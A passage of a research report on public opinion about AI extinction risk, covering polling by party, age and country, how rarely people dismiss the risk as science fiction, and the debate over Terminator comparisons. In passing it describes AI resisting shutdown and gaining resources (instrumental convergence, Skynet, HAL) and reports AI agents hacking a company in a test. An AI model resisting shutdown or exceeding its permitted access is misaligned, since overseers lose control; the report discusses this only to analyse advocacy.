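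The questions may also contribute, since YouGov asked how concerned people were, while Politico asked how great they thought the risk was. Liberals and conservatives who think extinction is equally likely may differ in how readily they say they are worried. Checking this would require a poll that asked the same people both questions and reported the answers by party and ideology.

The partisan gap is new, whatever its exact size. In 2019, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider AI a threat to humanity, and in 2023 conservatives were about as concerned as liberals. One possible reason is that people take cues from politicians they trust. Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. But politicians and activists haven't divided strictly by party, since Trump's ally Steve Bannon has also called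 for federal action on AI.

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about what to do about AI than about how it will turn out. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years. But 80 percent of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 58 percent of Republicans. The gap was smaller in Politico's results, with 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters in favour of a pause. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, nevertheless called the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" striking, because Americans are so divided on almost everything else.

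### Age, sex and use of AI

In April 2023, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and older to be concerned about AI ending humanity. In the Annenberg survey, 47 percent of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and older, a smaller relative gap. But CBS News reported in September 2026 that views of AI did not closely follow age. The gap may have narrowed as more people heard the warnings, or age may matter less for some questions than for others.

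There is less evidence on sex. Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes research on psychology and reasoning, studied 16 concerns about AI and found that women were slightly more worried than men. All the demographic traits together, including age, sex and politics, explained only 8 percent of the differences in how worried people were about AI in general. That figure could be different for worry about extinction.

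In April 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 percent overall.

In 2026, people who used AI a lot worried about it less. Marketplace reported this from the Chapman survey, though its correspondent couldn't tell whether familiarity with AI increases trust or optimists use AI more. In the Annenberg survey, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month.

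A change in who uses AI could explain the reversal. Frequent users in April 2023 had started using AI tools within months of ChatGPT's release. They were probably younger and more interested in technology than most people, and may already have been following debates about its dangers. By mid-2026, 79 percent of Americans had used AI in the past month.

Or there may be no reversal, because YouGov's earlier questions were about extinction, while Annenberg's was about AI's overall impact. An engineer who relies on AI every day might expect it to do the country good but still worry about extinction after seeing how quickly the systems improve. In YouGov's survey about "a technology", people who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as everyone else, at 43 percent. To tell the two explanations apart, a pollster would need to ask about extinction again and compare people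 who use AI often with people who don't.

### Outside the United States

Most of this evidence is American, and little from other countries is directly comparable. The British surveys of 2023 and 2024 asked people to choose among causes of extinction or think of their own, so their results can't be compared with American figures for concern about AI alone.

More recent British polling is about AI in general. In April 2026, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over and found that 41 percent were afraid of AI and 24 percent thought it was positive for humanity. The 41 percent may include people who fear losing a job or being deceived, so it doesn't measure concern about extinction.

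A poll in Russia came closer to the extinction argument by asking whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. The pollster Russian Field and the science website Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults between 3 and 6 November 2026. Fifty-nine percent thought the fears were justified and 31 percent thought they were exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) ("Most Russians call the threat of losing control over AI real").

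The Russian age pattern is the reverse of the American one. Among Russians aged 18 to 29, 49 percent considered the fears justified, compared with 68 percent of those over 60. The question was about losing control of AI, which people can expect without thinking everyone will die. In the 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63 percent of Americans thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI, 10 points more than thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

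No comparable poll on extinction seems to cover the European Union as a whole or any country in Asia east of Russia, so nobody can yet say whether Americans are unusually worried. The closest European figure is from the Netherlands, where 11 percent of respondents named AI when asked an open question about causes of extinction.

### How much the news of summer 2026 changed

Quinnipiac published its 73 percent just after a summer in which AI agents had hacked a company and researchers had warned of extinction. The poll can't show whether this news raised the figure, because there is no earlier result from the same question. YouGov's series is the nearest substitute, but its comparison of 2023 with 2026 can't show whether liberals became more worried before the summer or during it. The rise from 37 to 43 percent in 2025, if it was real, came a year before these events.

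Answers to broader questions, which pollsters have repeated more often, hardly changed. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that 55 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after all the news, it was 53 percent. The big change came earlier, when the figure rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. YouGov's surveys show a similar pattern. The share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, and was 46 percent around the start of April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

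The Annenberg survey gives the best evidence on the months just before the September warnings, because it interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent over the same period, so the survey could detect a large shift in opinion. Its second wave ended on 19 July, too early to capture any effect of the resignation at Anthropic or the calls for a slowdown.

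So the news can't be credited with any measured rise in acceptance of extinction risk, though it may have caused one. Someone who already expected AI to make life worse could have first heard about extinction risk in September and begun to worry about it without changing their answer to a question about daily life.

Some people also doubt that the AI leaders who give the warning are sincere. About half of Politico's respondents thought leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26 percent thought such statements were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

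## How often people dismiss AI concern as science fiction

Advocates worry that people will reject warnings about AI extinction risk because they sound like science fiction. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people concerned about AI risk exchange ideas, one reader of a Rethink Priorities report wrote that fear of "being seen as sci-fi" had been a major consideration in how the community talked about AI. The reader was surprised by how few people in the report had dismissed the risk as science fiction.

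### What counts as a science-fiction dismissal

People make a science-fiction dismissal when they reject the risk and say the reason is that it belongs to fiction. People also reject the risk, or the call to act on it, for other reasons. Some think other problems come first, though they may consider extinction from AI possible. Some expect AI to stay under control because people program it and can switch it off. Others think AI isn't capable enough to threaten anyone, often because it lacks feelings or consciousness. And some see AI as just another technology that people will learn to live with, as they did with the telephone.

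An advocate would have to answer each of these people differently. Explaining why an off switch might not work won't persuade someone who thinks climate change is more urgent. Not mentioning films can help only with people who have films in mind.

Some remarks are harder to classify. The remark "that only happens in films, but AI will take jobs" counts as dismissing extinction risk as science fiction, but it would be wrong to count the speaker as unconcerned about AI.

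People can also mention a film without dismissing the concern. In Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, which covered October's AP-NORC poll, a Minnesota truck driver brought up *The Terminator*, saying that people relate to the film and that he didn't know where AI was going to end up. The article also describes the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction", using the reference to present the risk as more serious.

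Remarks that give several reasons at once are the hardest to classify. One American told Rethink Priorities that he or she didn't believe in "catastrophic fairy tales", that humans create and program AI, and that it has no conscience. This respondent dismissed the risk as fiction, though not specifically science fiction, and also made an argument about control. Rethink Priorities used the remark to illustrate the argument about control. Another respondent called extinction "really far-fetched", which only means very unlikely and doesn't imply a comparison to fiction.

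### Why people disagreed with the 2023 statement

The best evidence on how common these reasons are comes from Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023), a follow-up to its June survey on the Center for AI Safety's statement. Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded anyone who had answered its earlier surveys about AI. Respondents said whether they agreed with the statement and briefly explained why in their own words.

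One researcher read the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed and assigned each comment to one or more themes. A second reviewed the results and coded the comments again. They counted only what a respondent had explicitly written. For example, someone who wrote that AI was nothing to worry about didn't count as denying that it would cause extinction.

The researchers gave fiction its own theme, "Scifi". The table's last column shows each share multiplied by 26 percent, the proportion of American adults who disagreed with the statement in June.

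| Theme | What respondents wrote | Share of those who disagreed | Rough share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or other problems matter more | 36% | 9% |
| Not extinction | AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 6% |
| Not yet | AI isn't a threat at present | 21.6% | 6% |
| Control | People program AI, and can regulate it or switch it off | 8.8% | 2% |
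| Benefits | AI does good, or will | 8.8% | 2% |
| Not capable | AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5.0% | 1% |
| Scifi | The fear comes from films or belongs in them | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Not physical | AI has no body | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The 2.9 percent is ten people. One thought that those who worry about AI "watch a little too many sci fi movies", and another wrote that a popular subject in fiction wasn't necessarily likely to become reality.

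Respondents probably cited other priorities most often in large part because of the statement's wording, since many objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They might have given different reasons if the statement had mentioned only AI. But many also brought up climate change, which the statement leaves out. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43.3 percent cited other priorities, compared with 27.8 percent of older respondents. This could help explain why the youngest adults disagreed most with the statement in June, but Rethink Priorities had not planned this age comparison in advance and wants a larger study to confirm it.

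The people who said "not yet" were judging the AI of 2023. One respondent couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. Rethink Priorities noticed that many treated AI's weakness at the time as a reason not to worry yet, without explaining why it would stay weak or why people would have time to react. By late 2026, AI agents had hacked a company during a test, so this argument should now be harder to make. Some of these people may now accept the risk, while others may reject it for a new reason, possibly that it sounds like science fiction. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey.

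Films may have influenced some of the other answers too. Several respondents thought AI couldn't be dangerous without emotions or consciousness, and two thought it would need a body. Film villains such as the Terminator usually have at least one of these, so a person who learned from films what a dangerous machine looks like may reasonably conclude that a chatbot isn't one, without calling the risk fictional.

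### From ten people to a share of the population

Multiplying 2.9 percent by 26 percent gives about 0.8 percent of American adults, or one in 130. This figure is based on ten comments, so chance could have made it quite different. With the margin of error, the range is about 1.6 to 5.3 percent of those who disagreed, or 0.4 to 1.4 percent of all adults.

The calculation also combines two different samples. Rethink Priorities weighted the June sample to match the adult population but did not weight the follow-up, in which 31 percent disagreed and half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger. Reasons differed somewhat by age, with 28.4 percent of those above the median age denying that AI would cause extinction, compared with 19.1 percent of younger respondents. If older people are also more likely to blame films, the true share is higher than 0.8 percent.

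The researchers also did not code the comments of people who agreed with the statement, were neutral or had no opinion. A neutral respondent might well consider the whole subject science fiction. Some of the people who disagreed accepted that AI was dangerous and objected only to ranking it with nuclear war.

People also don't always know or report their real reasons. Rethink Priorities warned that the comments might be rationalisations, and that people might still object if somebody answered the reason they gave. One contributor to the forum discussion suspected that this was happening with science fiction. They thought the other risks in the statement sound like serious problems, while extinction from AI sounds like the plot of a film. Someone who reacts this way might write only that nuclear war is worse.

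If everyone who denied that AI would cause extinction was really thinking of *The Terminator*, adding them to the ten already counted would bring science-fiction dismissals to at most 26 percent of those who disagreed, or 7 percent of adults. This is an extreme assumption, because some of them gave other reasons, such as human control. Respondents who were thinking of a film also seem to have had little reason not to say so, since calling a warning a film plot makes the speaker sound sensible. Still, the question asked for a brief answer, and the 7 percent leaves out anyone who had the same reaction but wrote about other priorities instead.

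### People who rule out the risk

As a rough check, YouGov found in April 2023 that 10 percent of Americans thought it impossible for AI to end the human race. That figure covers every reason for ruling out the risk, including faith in human control and, presumably, faith in God. In Rethink Priorities' June survey, a similar share, 13 percent, answered exactly zero. The report's author added in the forum discussion that around 30 percent gave an answer between 0 and 4 percent.

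YouGov's figure suggests that only a small minority reject the possibility of AI-caused extinction outright. Most sceptics accept that it could happen, if only in principle. The share who dismiss the risk as science fiction could be higher than this figure, because someone who thinks the idea comes from films may still tick "not very likely" to be on the safe side.

A British poll came closer to asking sceptics for their reasons. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports on a survey of 2,003 adults by the polling company Public First in March 2023. Around half of those with an opinion thought advanced AI had less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing human extinction within a hundred years. Of these sceptics, 61 percent said that something else was more likely to destroy human civilisation, and 12 percent said that nobody would develop advanced AI in that time.

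The first answer isn't really a reason to think extinction from AI is unlikely, because nuclear war could be the greater danger even if AI were a serious one. But the answer resembles the most common theme in the American comments, which suggests that many people compare AI with other threats even when a pollster asks only about AI.

Dupont and colleagues also wrote that the public no longer saw human-level AI within their lifetimes as science fiction. They based this on respondents' typical forecast that it would arrive in the 2030s. The poll shows that people expected it soon, but not that they had stopped associating it with films. A person could expect human-level AI by 2035 and still dismiss a robot uprising as fiction.

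### People who see an ordinary technology

Rethink Priorities had no theme for people who think AI is just another technology, but the polling company Gallup asked about this view in 2025. In Gallup's *AI*, 49 percent of American adults called AI "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", which humans would learn to use to improve their lives and society. Another 49 percent said it was very different from earlier advances and threatened to harm humans and society.

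The even split makes this view look far more common than dismissing AI concern as science fiction, but the question didn't mention extinction. Each option also combined two claims, so neither suited someone who thought AI was unlike anything before it and would be wonderful, or someone who thought it would do ordinary harm, as cars and social media have. The 49 percent who chose the first option may therefore include people who worry about AI but don't see it as a wholly new kind of threat.

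People who call AI ordinary don't necessarily welcome it. In the same survey, 64 percent said they would avoid using AI in their own lives for as long as possible, so at least 13 percent (49 + 64 − 100) planned to avoid a technology they also expected to improve people's lives.

Among people who used generative AI such as ChatGPT every day, 71 percent saw AI as just another technology, compared with 35 percent of those who never used it. Gallup suggested that acceptance of AI may grow as more people use it. If so, advocates might increasingly face people who find AI too familiar to be frightening, rather than too much like a film. But, as with the Chapman survey, people who were already optimistic about AI may have been quicker to use it.

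### What people think of when they hear "AI"

People may still remember the films even though few dismiss AI concern as science fiction. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) analysed a representative survey from March 2020 that asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. Two coders independently sorted the answers into categories, and an answer could fall into more than one.

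Forty-eight percent of respondents gave a general answer about science and technology, and "robots" was by far the most common. Thirteen percent mentioned dangers that nobody can control once they are loose, which the researchers called a Pandora's box. They included 56 people, about 3 percent of the sample, who mentioned the end of the world or AI taking over. Eleven percent named a portrayal in science fiction, most often *The Terminator* or its Skynet (35 people), followed by *I, Robot* (15), the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (12) and HAL or *2001* (10).

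One person in nine thought of fiction immediately, but only about one in fifty thought of *The Terminator*. Films may also have influenced the "robots" answers, though people who wrote "robots" could equally have been thinking of car factory robots or robot vacuum cleaners. *Scary Robots* (2019), an earlier survey of public responses to AI, found that 25 percent of respondents thought AI meant robots, while 42 percent could give a plausible definition.

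People who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as those who didn't. Brewer and colleagues measured support on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about AI's development, public funding for research and a possible ban. After they accounted for traits such as age, education and politics, people who had mentioned science fiction scored 0.03 points lower than those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. People who had mentioned a Pandora's box scored 0.26 points lower.

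On average, people who named a film supported AI about as much as those who didn't. This suggests that naming a film didn't usually go with dismissing the danger, which should have raised support, or with fear, which should have lowered it. However, some could have been dismissive and others frightened, leaving the average unchanged. Support for AI also isn't the same as acceptance of extinction risk, since a person can favour public funding for AI research because they fear where AI might lead.

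Brewer and colleagues collected these answers more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Many people now use AI at work, and a new survey would probably find more mentions of chatbots and perhaps fewer of films. The answers still show that a film can be the first thing a person associates with AI without determining their opinion of it.

### If a poll offered "science fiction" as an answer

No published poll seems to have offered "it's science fiction" as a reason for rejecting extinction risk. The ten Americans who gave that reason in Rethink Priorities' survey did so unprompted, and a larger share of people would almost certainly choose it if a poll listed it.

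People who volunteer reasons have to think of them and type them, and most stop after one or two. A list shows them reasons they hadn't considered, and ticking a box takes little effort. The British surveys on causes of extinction found the same kind of gap for AI.

The size of the increase would depend on how the question was designed. If people could choose only one reason, many might still choose other priorities, and the share choosing science fiction could stay below 10%. If they could tick every reason they agreed with, a large share might tick science fiction, including people whose original reaction had nothing to do with films. A pollster could measure the difference by randomly giving half of the respondents an empty text box and the other half a list of reasons.

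Volunteered answers are the better guide to what an advocate will hear when she raises the subject with a stranger. The share of people who tick a listed answer would show how many might agree once someone else suggested it, as prominent people were doing on television in September 2026.

### Science fiction as a public rebuttal

On 17 September 2026, Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, told Bloomberg TV that concerns about human extinction were "much more science fiction than science". According to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, he accepted that AI poses some risks, including to cybersecurity, and said the industry could work on "practical engineering problems".

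The investor Steve Eisman, known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, was blunter. He told CNBC that "this whole Terminator thing is garbage", as Asianet Newsable reported that month in *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

Besides making the comparison, both men questioned the industry's motives. Ng said the industry had stoked such fears before, apparently to gain publicity and influence regulation, and thought it was doing so again. Eisman argued that AI companies had little protection from competitors and were manufacturing a crisis so that new rules would protect them. An advocate who persuaded either man that *The Terminator* was irrelevant would still have to answer the accusation about motives.

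Other prominent critics rejected the risk without mentioning fiction. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and called it irresponsible to scare people, according to Financial Express' *Scaring people is unnecessary*. Asianet Newsable reported that President Trump called concerns about AI "a hoax", which implies that someone is lying, not that people have been sincerely misled by films.

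Nobody appears to have counted how often public figures use each of these rebuttals, so a few memorable remarks can't show which is most common. These remarks may still lead advocates to overestimate how often the public thinks this way. Ng's phrase made headlines, and a campaigner who follows the news will have seen it several times. If the rough 2023 estimate still holds, she would have to talk to about 130 randomly chosen people to expect to meet one who volunteers it.

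Politico's result on suspicion of the companies' motives isn't directly comparable with Rethink Priorities' result on science fiction. Politico's respondents judged an explanation the pollster gave them, while Rethink Priorities' respondents had to think of science fiction themselves. The two results therefore don't show that suspicion is a much bigger obstacle. A fairer test would be a poll that offered both explanations to the same people.

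## The arguments for and against mentioning science fiction

Few people volunteer science fiction as their reason for rejecting extinction risk, but many advocates still avoid mentioning films. In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper discussed the risk on the policy podcast *The Weeds*. The host, Matthew Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the threat in it was real. Piper replied that she didn't think AI risk looked much like *Terminator*. A writer using the name skluug argued in an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*, that she should have said yes.

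### The case for avoiding films

Advocates seldom spell out the argument for avoidance. It needs four premises:

1. People who hear about AI extinction risk think of films.
2. Thinking of films makes the risk less credible to them.
3. An advocate who mentions a film strengthens the link.
4. Staying silent about films, or saying that the real risk is different, weakens it.

Piper was most direct about credibility. She said that "crazy sci-fi", in which robots come to loathe humanity and shoot nearly everyone, had damaged work on AI risk, because anyone picturing that would find the idea ridiculous. In a 2018 interview, the podcaster Sam Harris called the "Hollywood scenario" of spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear". His guest, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. Dylan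 Matthews of Vox titled an article "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier."

People who work on AI risk often find that others bring up science fiction. In MIT Media Lab's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) begins with his complaint that more than half the time when he introduces advanced AI, the first thing he hears is a question about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

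But these people talk about dangerous AI for a living, and only about one American in nine named science fiction in the 2020 survey of what AI brings to mind. That question didn't mention danger, though, and a warning about extinction might bring films to mind more often.

The political scientist Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people judge unfamiliar things by whatever examples come easily to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. History offers very few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, so people use fictional ones.

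The premises of the argument against mentioning science fiction partly conflict. If nearly everyone already thinks of *The Terminator* when they hear about AI risk, one more mention can't do much harm. A mention could do a lot of harm if hardly anyone makes that connection, but then advocates who don't bring up films have little to fear from them. The argument is strongest for an audience that knows the films but hasn't yet connected them with the warning.

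An advocate who says "this isn't like *The Terminator*" still reminds the audience of the film. If mentioning the film strengthens its link to AI risk, disavowing it does too, so a disavowal helps only if the denial outweighs the reminder. Advocates can avoid this by not mentioning the film, but Piper couldn't, because her host had just played it.

### Why fiction isn't evidence

Yudkowsky also has an objection unrelated to credibility, which he calls generalisation from fictional evidence. This is the fallacy of drawing conclusions about the real world from things invented for a story. He coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

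Writers choose events that make a good story, which may not be the likely ones. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A writer also has to settle each detail, such as which weapon the hero is holding, whereas a forecaster can assign probabilities to several possibilities. If a plot has ten independent details and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten come true is only about 11 percent.

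Yudkowsky thinks that starting from a film also skips most of the work of forecasting. He measures that work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking one future out of 2^100 would take 100 bits, and after the first 98 only four candidates would remain. Nearly all the work is therefore in narrowing the possibilities to a shortlist. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has put that future on the shortlist without the evidence for it.

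This argument would hold even if film references persuaded everybody, because the plot of *The Terminator* is no evidence either way on whether AI will kill people. It also applies to sceptics who dismiss the risk because a screenwriter thought of it.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also says he thinks *The Matrix* makes people picture robot armies and ask who will win, when they should be asking what kinds of AI people could build and how much depends on the way they start. He adds that anyone who wanted to corrupt the debate could force everyone to begin by refuting *The Terminator*. This is an argument against disavowing science fiction as well as against comparing AI risk to it, although Yudkowsky himself usually disavowed the comparison by replying "Well, no, not exactly".

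He cited findings that glimpsing a single word can strongly influence estimates of probability, to show how easily films might distort judgement. Other teams later failed to replicate several famous results from that kind of priming research, so his psychological evidence is weaker than it looked in 2007.

### The case for saying yes

Skluug argues that the fictional and real threats both come from an AI that is more powerful than humans and has goals they don't share. A listener who asks whether the risk is like *The Terminator* already understands this. An advocate who answers "no" wastes that understanding and makes the listener feel stupid.

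Harris and Piper objected that machines in films hate people, whereas the real worry is a system that harms people because they are in its way. The underlying idea, which researchers call instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals could all have reason to gain resources and prevent anyone from switching them off.

But Skynet doesn't hate anyone either. In the first *Terminator* film, a character explains that it "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. HAL in *2001* also turns on the crew after they discuss disconnecting it, because it thinks disconnection would endanger the mission. Skluug suspects that critics are remembering *The Matrix*, whose villain gives a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

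Yglesias defended the comparison in April 2022, in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, and pointed out that the first two *Terminator* films give different explanations for why Skynet attacks humanity. In the first, its designers fail to specify what they want, and a defence system meant to deal with threats decides that all humans are threats. In the second, humans are a threat to Skynet because it can't achieve its goals if they switch it off. Advocates worry about both problems.

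Matthews's article did not help the case for disavowal. It described two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the second, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". Matthews apparently replied under skluug's essay, admitting that he hadn't seen the film for a while.

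Disavowing science fiction can also confuse people. If an advocate says the risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, then describes a powerful AI that wipes out humanity to stop people from interfering with it, listeners may wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the advocate is hiding something. Skluug adds that people find the film silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it. An advocate who believes a machine might do so can't avoid seeming silly by denying the comparison.

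Finally, a well-known film conveys the stakes in a few words. Piper offered the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison, but that suggests a business selling something dangerous and won't make anyone think of human extinction. Making extinction vivid may not help, though, since extinction has ranked last in tests of different messages about AI.

Yglesias wrote a sample conversation to show how an advocate might use *The Terminator*. A researcher says his team tries to stop intelligent computers from pursuing destructive goals, and a stranger asks whether that is like the film. "Basically!" the researcher answers. He is worried about what Skynet does off-screen, not about androids with shotguns. He adds that blowing up the company, as the heroine tries to do in the second film, wouldn't work because others would build the same thing.

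### What the comparison leaves out

Skluug accepts that the *Terminator* films mislead people in three ways. One is that most of the plot is about a time-travelling assassin, which has nothing to do with AI risk. But people who ask whether the risk is like *The Terminator* presumably aren't asking about time travel.

Humans and machines are also roughly evenly matched in *The Terminator*. The machines never do anything especially clever, whereas many advocates expect a system far more intelligent than people to win before anyone can organise a resistance. Skluug replies that this would make the real risk worse than the one in the film, rather than dissimilar to it. But the difference may matter to an audience, because people who expect a long war might think that armies could deal with the problem when it arises.

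The third objection is that an AI catastrophe might not resemble the one in *The Terminator*. Skynet is a single system that quickly becomes dangerous, while some researchers expect many systems to take over gradually. The film would be a poor introduction to a gradual loss of control that nobody noticed until it was too late.

Readers of the essay objected that it had overlooked people's tendency to picture robots. Someone who hears "yes, like *The Terminator*" may imagine a metal skeleton and conclude that AI without a body is safe. The author conceded that this was a serious omission but still thought it better for listeners to remember an unlikely image than to remember nothing.

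Another reader suggested that listeners might think advocates got the worry from a film. That would damage an advocate's credibility even if the listener understood the comparison. Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided people concerned about AI safety into those with problems that somebody might be able to address and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Explaining that Skynet acts from self-preservation wouldn't answer Green, because his complaint is about where the belief came from. An advocate could answer him by giving reasons that don't depend on any film, ideally before the listener stops listening.

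The same reader thought that engineers and policy staff would react worse to film references than the general public, since their work rewards practical thinking. But another reader, who had often explained AI risk to people, found that mentioning *The Terminator* rarely made the risk seem less plausible and made the danger feel more real. Both could be right about their own audiences.

### Campaigners against "killer robots"

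Advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, faced this problem years earlier. The political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She had also described the campaign in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

When worried scientists first asked disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because they feared that people would see the issue as science fiction. They did not launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until 2013, six years after scientists had begun to raise the alarm. Fear of the comparison was probably not the only reason for the delay, but the case shows that some people may avoid the subject altogether, rather than just leave out vivid references to science fiction.

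Apart from their dramatic name, the groups avoided references to films after the launch. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and in meetings with governments they talked about "fully autonomous weapons" and the laws of war. Their coordinator, Mary Wareham, said that they had disavowed the Terminator in their first press release and kept doing so.

Advocates who avoid mentioning science fiction can't stop their opponents from bringing it up. According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* on the floor of a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, but opponents used science fiction to dismiss the campaigners' arguments as hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

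Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, called science fiction "the elephant in the room" and recommended raising it first, then dropping it and turning to the real world. A campaigner facing sceptical officials can ease the conversation by acknowledging the comparison with a film that they already have in mind, perhaps with a joke, so that both sides can move on to the law.

Garlasco's advice is one professional's judgement, not a measurement. Interviews are a good way to learn why campaigners chose a tactic, but campaigners may not know whether it worked. The campaigners could also point to weapons that armies already used and explain how the next ones would differ, an advantage that people warning about extinction lack.

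### Critics who think films frighten people too much

Sceptics of AI risk often complain that films are too persuasive. *Policymakers, Don't Take Your Clues from "Techno-pocalypse" Movies* (2016), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, dismisses warnings about losing control of AI as part of a "paranoia about evil machines" that is more than 200 years old. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) blames dystopian stories for pushing policy towards precaution, which could slow or halt useful progress.

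A law article published by Santa Clara University examines proposals to pause AI development, ban it temporarily or require licences. Drawing on social science, it argues that decades of science fiction about murderous computers and androids encourage audiences to see AI negatively, and that policymakers should account for this distortion before making decisions. It also warns that a pause might be hard to end, because people tend to keep existing rules, and that licences could hold back innovation and competition.

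Those last two warnings would be just as strong if nobody had ever made a film about AI. A belief can be true even if a film caused it. A person who first heard about tsunamis from a disaster film isn't wrong to fear them. But the article's argument gives policymakers a reason to check whether the fear of AI has any other basis.

Heffernan, in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes further and treats the fear of superintelligent machines as a distraction. She traces it to people in the AI industry who read fiction literally, and thinks it lets them avoid responsibility for the environmental and social damage their industry does. Her explanation is about the people who issue the warnings, so audience reactions to film references cannot confirm or refute it.

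These critics and the advocates who avoid films disagree about how films affect people. Mentioning films should raise acceptance of the risk if films mostly frighten people into wanting restrictions, and lower it if they mostly make the risk look ridiculous. Both effects could occur, in different people or at different times. Years of watching films about dangerous robots might make someone uneasy about AI, while a single mention of *The Terminator* makes the speaker sound foolish.

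Yglesias used the sceptics' annoyance as an argument for the comparison with science fiction. He quoted a BBC article likening *The Terminator* to *Jaws*, which had given people a false idea of sharks, and concluded that if complacent researchers dislike the *Terminator* films, worried researchers should embrace them. But sceptics may be as wrong about the public as anyone else, and frightening people doesn't necessarily get them to support research. Yglesias also wasn't sure it mattered whether the public understood the issue.

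### The asteroid films

Skluug offers one historical case in which films seem to have helped. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, described it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In 1994, people saw news coverage of a comet hitting Jupiter, and in 1998 the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew a lot of public attention. In Ord's account, this coincided with political support for work on asteroid impacts. The support stayed bipartisan, and the work achieved much of its mission.

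To show that the films helped, someone would have to separate their effect from the comet's. Opinion polls and budget records from before the comet, between the comet and the films, and after the films would help. If support had jumped in 1994 and stayed level in 1998, the comet would explain the rise. If it had jumped only after the films, they would be a plausible cause, though astronomers were also lobbying for money. Ord gives no such figures, and he uses the word "coincided," which does not imply causation.

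Ord was talking about new blockbusters that reach millions of people at once, so even if their effect were proven, we would learn little about the effect of an advocate mentioning a film from 1984. Ord's point is more relevant to another of Yglesias's suggestions, that people who want the public to understand AI risk should create new popular stories about it. Yglesias imagined a hit film of Asimov's *The Caves of Steel*, which would give journalists a reason to explain why Asimov's three laws of robotics wouldn't keep real AI safe.

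Asteroids were also an easier case because nobody doubts that they exist or that they hit planets, and the public had just seen a comet hit one. Films about AI takeover have no such real event to draw on. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks.

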